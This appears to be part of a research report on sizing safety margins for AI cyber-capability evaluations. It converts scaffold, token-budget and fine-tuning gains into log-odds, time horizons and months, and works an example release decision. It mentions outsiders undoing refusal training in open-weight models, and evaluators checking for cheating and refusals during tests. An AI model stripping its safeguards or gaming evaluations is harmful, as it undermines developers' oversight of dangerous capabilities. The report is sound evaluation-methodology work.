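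### Log-odds and time horizon

The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)).

METR's gain from a 30% to a 38% success rate was about 0.36 in log-odds (from −0.85 to −0.49). The same log-odds gain would raise a 1% success rate to only 1.4% and a 95% rate to 96.5%.

Gains in log-odds can also be added together, which helps to separate their causes. Palisade used a new agent to raise GPT-4o's score from 26 to 79 of 85 InterCode tasks, a log-odds gain of about 3.4. But the 26 came from one attempt per task and the 79 from five. The old agent solved 43 tasks with ten attempts at each, so extra attempts explain at most about 0.8 of the gain and the new agent at least 2.6.

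Log-odds gains become unreliable when a model solves almost none or almost all of the tasks. Going from 30 to 31 solved tasks out of 100 adds 0.05 to the log-odds, while going from 1 to 2 adds 0.70, so one lucky solve can produce an apparent gain twice as large as METR's. At 0% or 100%, the log-odds are infinite.

Log-odds also depend on which tasks the testers chose. A time horizon depends on this less, because it takes the length of each task into account. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula that links the two units:

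log-odds of success = β × ln(h / t).

Here t is the length of a task, h is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If an improvement adds the same amount Δ to the log-odds of success on every task, it multiplies the horizon by e^(Δ/β). METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.82. With that β, METR's log-odds gain of 0.36 would make a horizon about 1.5 times longer, and Palisade's gain of 3.4 would make it about 60 times longer.

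These conversions are only illustrations. They apply one model's slope to other models and tasks, and assume that all tasks in an average score are equally difficult. In a suite that mixes easy and hard tasks, the same rise in the average requires a larger improvement on each task, so the true factors are probably larger.

Horizons are also imprecise. METR's confidence intervals often extend from about half the estimate to twice the estimate, mostly because a different choice of tasks would give a different result. The 50% horizon can even fall when a model's performance improves. In one check, a METR researcher altered Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. Fewer failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, which lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 but nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over 2 hours. A scaffold that only prevented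 careless mistakes could therefore seem to reduce a model's skill, so an evaluator should report both horizons.

### Months of progress

Months are the easiest unit to use in a decision because a developer can compare them with the time until the next test. A gain in months is the number of times the horizon doubled, multiplied by the time new models take to double it.

In AISI's tests, a larger token budget raised the best models' 80% horizon from about 2 hours to 14 hours, or 2.8 doublings. At the 4.7-month doubling time AISI measured with small budgets, that is about 13 months of progress. If the trend is 60% steeper, as AISI found with large budgets, it is about 8 months.

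Thirteen months is roughly how long it would be before a new model could do with 2.5 million tokens what the best current models do with 50 million. Eight months is roughly how far back one would have to go to find a model with a 2-hour horizon at 50 million tokens. Both estimates assume steady trends. The second also assumes that the 4.7-month estimate, which covers models since late 2024, holds for the past year's models, because the 60% figure is based only on those.

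The Lyptus rerun is a second data set. Its rise from 3.1 to 10.5 hours equals about 10 months of progress at the 5.7-month doubling time The Decoder reports. If second attempts explain as much of that rise as possible, the larger budget alone would have reached only 4.5 hours, a gain of about 3 months.

This table puts three results on the same scale, using a β of 0.82 throughout:

| Result | Gain in log-odds | Horizon multiplied by | Months at a 4.7-month doubling time |
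|---|---|---|---|
| METR's better scaffolds (30% to 38%) | 0.36 | 1.5 | 3 |
| AISI's larger token budget (2 to 14 hours) | 1.6 | 7 | 13 |
| Palisade's new agent and extra attempts (26 to 79 of 85 tasks) | 3.4 | about 60 | 28 |

The last row is a poor basis for a margin. Adding 3.4 would raise a model's solve rate from 10% to 77%, so a developer who did this routinely would restrict nearly every model. An evaluator whose test is bad enough to need such a margin should run a better one.

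The number of months that a given improvement equals also depends on the doubling time. At the 8-month doubling time that AISI estimated in November 2025, the same rise from 2 to 14 hours would have equalled 22 months. It therefore makes sense to record a margin in log-odds or horizon and convert it to months only when someone has to make a decision.

### Compute-equivalent gain

An earlier paper, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023), measured improvements in terms of training compute. It reviewed published techniques such as step-by-step prompting, web browsing and agent scaffolds, and estimated the compute-equivalent gain of each, which is how many times as much training compute a model would need to reach the same score without the technique.

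In a technique called verification, a model wrote 100 answers to each maths problem and a fine-tuned copy picked the best. With verification, a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 did better than a 175-billion-parameter version without it. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so verification was worth at least a 26-fold increase in training compute, although each final answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce.

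Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Any extra training they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. At the time, these results were a strong reason to think that a model's first score could seriously understate what people would later get it to do.

But Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers whose studies they used had reasons to choose benchmarks that made their techniques look good. Some of the large models used for comparison were also undertrained for their size, which inflated the gains. Step-by-step prompting had a gain of about 9 in its original study and a much smaller one in tests on later models.

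A model that can only produce text can't break into a server, however much training it receives, so no amount of compute is equivalent to a scaffold that lets it run commands. A large gain may also only mean that extra training does little for that task. The estimated gain from one combination of extra training and majority voting was 6 on one maths benchmark and 1.2 million on another. Davidson and colleagues considered some of their estimates implausibly high, and none of the estimates came from hacking tasks.

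They recommended a safety buffer, with protective measures starting at a lower skill level than the one considered dangerous. Their example was a rule Anthropic used in 2023, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts and a threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks.

Lowering the pass mark from 50% to 10% adds a margin of 2.2 in log-odds, or about 18 months on the assumptions above. However, an attacker who can retry may use up most of that margin without any new method. If attempts are independent and each has a 10% chance of success, at least one of seven will succeed 52% of the time. The rule therefore leaves much more room for later gains when the attacker has only one chance.

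### A forecast of gains per year

A safety margin has to cover a period of time, which the 2023 study did not address. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos used its estimates to work out how fast such gains were accumulating. They reduced each published gain to a guess for an "average task", then combined the gains, with a discount for overlap between techniques. For example, two groups of techniques with gains of 100 and 10 would combine to about 400 (100 × 10^0.6) instead of 1,000.

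The total grew about tenfold a year, though other reasonable discounts gave anything from fourfold to fortyfold. Lifland, Becker and Campos asked readers not to take the number too seriously, and it is still very uncertain when converted into months. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* assumes that training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, and its best guess is that better software adds a further 6.3-fold. A tenfold gain then equals about 18 months of growth in compute alone, or 8 months of growth in both. Depending on the discount and on whether software growth is counted, one year's enhancements could be worth anything from 5 to 29 months.

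METR's scaffold work, which also took about a year, gained only about 3 months by the rough conversion above. One reason for the difference is that the forecast counts training a model to follow instructions, with an estimated gain of 30. Developers now do this training before release, and in METR's experiment it accounted for 26 points, compared with 8 for the scaffolds. The forecast also combines results from many models, whereas repeated improvements to a single published model should bring diminishing returns. Lifland, Becker and Campos doubt that any enhancement could make GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming.

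Another option is to convert compute into time horizon. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model the horizon as a function of training compute and algorithms, based on the constant rates at which both horizon and compute grew from 2019 to 2025. The cyber trend has been less steady, so a fixed conversion rate looks doubtful for hacking. Lifland, Becker and Campos recommend that future work mostly track raw performance, which is also good advice for setting a margin.

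### METR's worst case for late 2025

METR used a margin of this kind in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to allow for new OpenAI models over the next six months, not for better elicitation of the same model. The report covered automated AI research and AI systems that spread by themselves, not hacking by criminals. But the method could work for elicitation too.

METR projected a worst-case horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for the model by April 2026, about five times the measured 2 hours 42 minutes. To get this figure, it resampled its data many times. For each sample, it calculated the model's horizon and how fast horizons had grown across OpenAI's earlier models, then projected the model's horizon forward. The projections started 60 days before the release date because OpenAI might have been using similar models internally by then. The worst case for each future date was the value that only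 2.5% of projections exceeded. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for the dangers it was considering.

In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Anyone who had treated METR's worst case for OpenAI as a limit for the whole industry would have been wrong within four months, though the result doesn't refute the forecast itself, because Mythos is Anthropic's model. METR had warned that its projection assumed no break in the trend, and a margin based on past elicitation gains depends on the same assumption.

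### Building the margin in steps

A safety margin does not replace a competent scaffold or a check for cheating and refusals, so the evaluator should deal with those first. The evaluator should then decide which attacker matters and test with the budget that attacker could afford. If the model has stopped solving harder tasks by the end of that budget, the margin needs little or no allowance for a larger one.

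If the curve is still rising, the evaluator should extend it to the number of tokens the attacker could buy by the time of the next test. In AISI's example, a model's score rises from 5% at 2 million tokens to 30% at 50 million. That is an increase of 2.1 in log-odds, larger than any plausible allowance for new scaffolds. Extending the curve in log-odds keeps the result below 100%.

Extrapolating far beyond the tested token budget is risky. On AISI's cyber ranges, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, and AISI saw no plateau in seven models released up to February 2026. But in METR's software tests, tokens beyond the first 5 million helped GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only modestly. About ten times the tested budget seems a sensible limit, and the evaluator can check the forecast by letting unfinished attempts on a few tasks continue.

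No study has measured a year of elicitation gains in hacking for a current model, so the allowance for new methods has to rest on judgment. The top of the plausible range for METR's GPT-4 experiment is a rise from 30% to about 46%, or 0.7 in log-odds. CyberEvolver's gain over repeated plain attempts, from 29% to 43%, is 0.6, though it started from a minimal scaffold. An allowance of 0.7, or about six months of progress, is therefore cautious but not extreme.

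Having the next test in six months instead of twelve doesn't justify halving this allowance. Gains from new methods arrive unevenly, and someone could publish a scaffold as good as CyberEvolver a week after the model's release. More frequent tests mainly reduce the chance that several such advances accumulate before the developer responds.

A model with published weights needs a further allowance, because outsiders can fine-tune it and the developer can't withdraw it when a new elicitation method appears. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, outsiders can also often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests. There is very little evidence on how much fine-tuning adds to the cyber skill of a strong current model, so the developer should test this before release. Until it has, the placeholder for this allowance is a second 0.7.

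### From a score of 30% to a release decision

Suppose specialists have decided that a model needs stronger protection once it succeeds in 75% of attempts on a suite of 100 difficult cyber tasks. An evaluator gives a new model five attempts at each task, with a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt. The model succeeds in 22% of attempts within 12.5 million tokens, 26% within 25 million and 30% within 50 million. Each doubling of tokens adds about 0.2 to the log-odds of success, and the success rate is still rising at the limit.

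The main concern is a criminal group that would pay $40 per target. At 20 cents per million tokens, $40 buys 200 million tokens now, and 400 million if the price halves before the next test, which is in six months. That is three doublings beyond the tested budget, or 0.6.

The evaluator also allows for chance. With 100 tasks, a measured 30% could come from a true rate as high as 39% if repeated attempts at the same task always have the same outcome. This adds another 0.4 to the margin.

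| Step | Added log-odds | Success rate after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Measured with 50 million tokens | – | 30% |
| Chance variation | 0.4 | 39% |
| Larger budget (400 million tokens) | 0.6 | 54% |
| New methods before the next test | 0.7 | 70% |
| Published weights | 0.7 | 83% |

The developer can host the model with its existing protections, because 70% is below the threshold, but it should not publish the weights. It should retest in six months, or sooner if a much better scaffold appears. The margin for hosting is 1.7 in log-odds, or about 14 months of progress at a 4.7-month doubling time. The margin for publishing the weights is 2.4, or about 20 months.

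These totals are cautious because they add a high estimate at every step, and the worst cases are unlikely to occur together. With no allowance for chance and METR's central estimate of 0.36 for new methods, the expected result after six months would be about 53%. An evaluator with better data could draw a value for each step from a range, repeat this thousands of times and use a high percentile of the totals, much as METR did.

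The choice of attacker can change the decision. An intelligence service willing to spend $10,000 on one target could buy 50 billion tokens, a thousand times the tested budget. Extrapolating the curve to that budget puts the hosted model at about 90%, but nobody has evidence that the curve continues that far. An evaluator concerned about this attacker should run a few of the hardest tasks at a very large budget instead of relying on the formula.

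### The costs of a large margin

If skill follows the trend, a 14-month margin means the developer will bring in stronger protections about 14 months earlier than it would without one. This is a real drawback because those protections also affect people who defend networks. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding vulnerabilities with recent models. Open weights have particular advantages for defenders because a company can run the model itself, without sending sensitive data to a provider.

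The harm from wrongly treating a model as over the threshold depends on what the developer does next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* describes a model that the company treated as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that it had reached that level, and still launched with the matching safeguards. For a hosted model, a false alarm may therefore mean extra checks and some wrongly refused requests. But if the developer decides not to publish a model's weights, defenders don't get the open model at all.

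Holding back weights also has limited benefit. If open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, as AISI estimates, a developer that withholds its weights may delay attackers' access by only about that long before someone else publishes a similar model. The delay is much more useful if defenders already have the closed model and use it to repair their systems.

A margin that is too small is harder to notice than one that is too large, because customers complain about unnecessary restrictions but not about a model being more dangerous than its score suggests. Even after an attack, investigators may not know which model the attacker used or whether the release test should have caught the skill. Developers therefore have good reason to accept some false alarms, especially when they can't reverse their decision.

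Developers could make such failures easier to see by publishing the forecast along with the score. In the example, the developer would state that it expects an attacker spending $40 to score no more than 70% within six months, then retest the same weights. One result above 70% would suggest that the margin was too small. If dozens of models all stayed near their original scores, the developer could reasonably reduce the margin.

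### When the test is too easy

If a model already solves nearly every task, with a score of 98% for example, the tasks are too easy, and adding a margin to the score can't show how the model would do on harder ones. Time horizons have the same limit. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, only five of which, out of 228, are that long. The 95% interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. At the 4.2-month doubling time that AISI derives from METR's software results, that interval spans about 11 months of progress, nearly as much as the whole margin for hosting in the example.

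Harder tests are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a personal essay by a METR researcher, estimates that having two specialists complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars. The essay predicts that by mid-2027, if progress continues at the same rate, no benchmark from 2026 or earlier will be able to rule out dangerous skill in the best models. It suggests trials with human users, expert forecasts and outside auditors as alternatives, but trials can take months, and forecasts and audits depend heavily on trust.

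A developer with only a saturated test should treat the model as having crossed the threshold until harder tests show otherwise. This may sometimes mean treating a harmless model as dangerous, but it gives the developer a reason to pay for harder tests. Adding a fixed margin to a saturated score would let the developer keep using a test that can no longer detect improvement.
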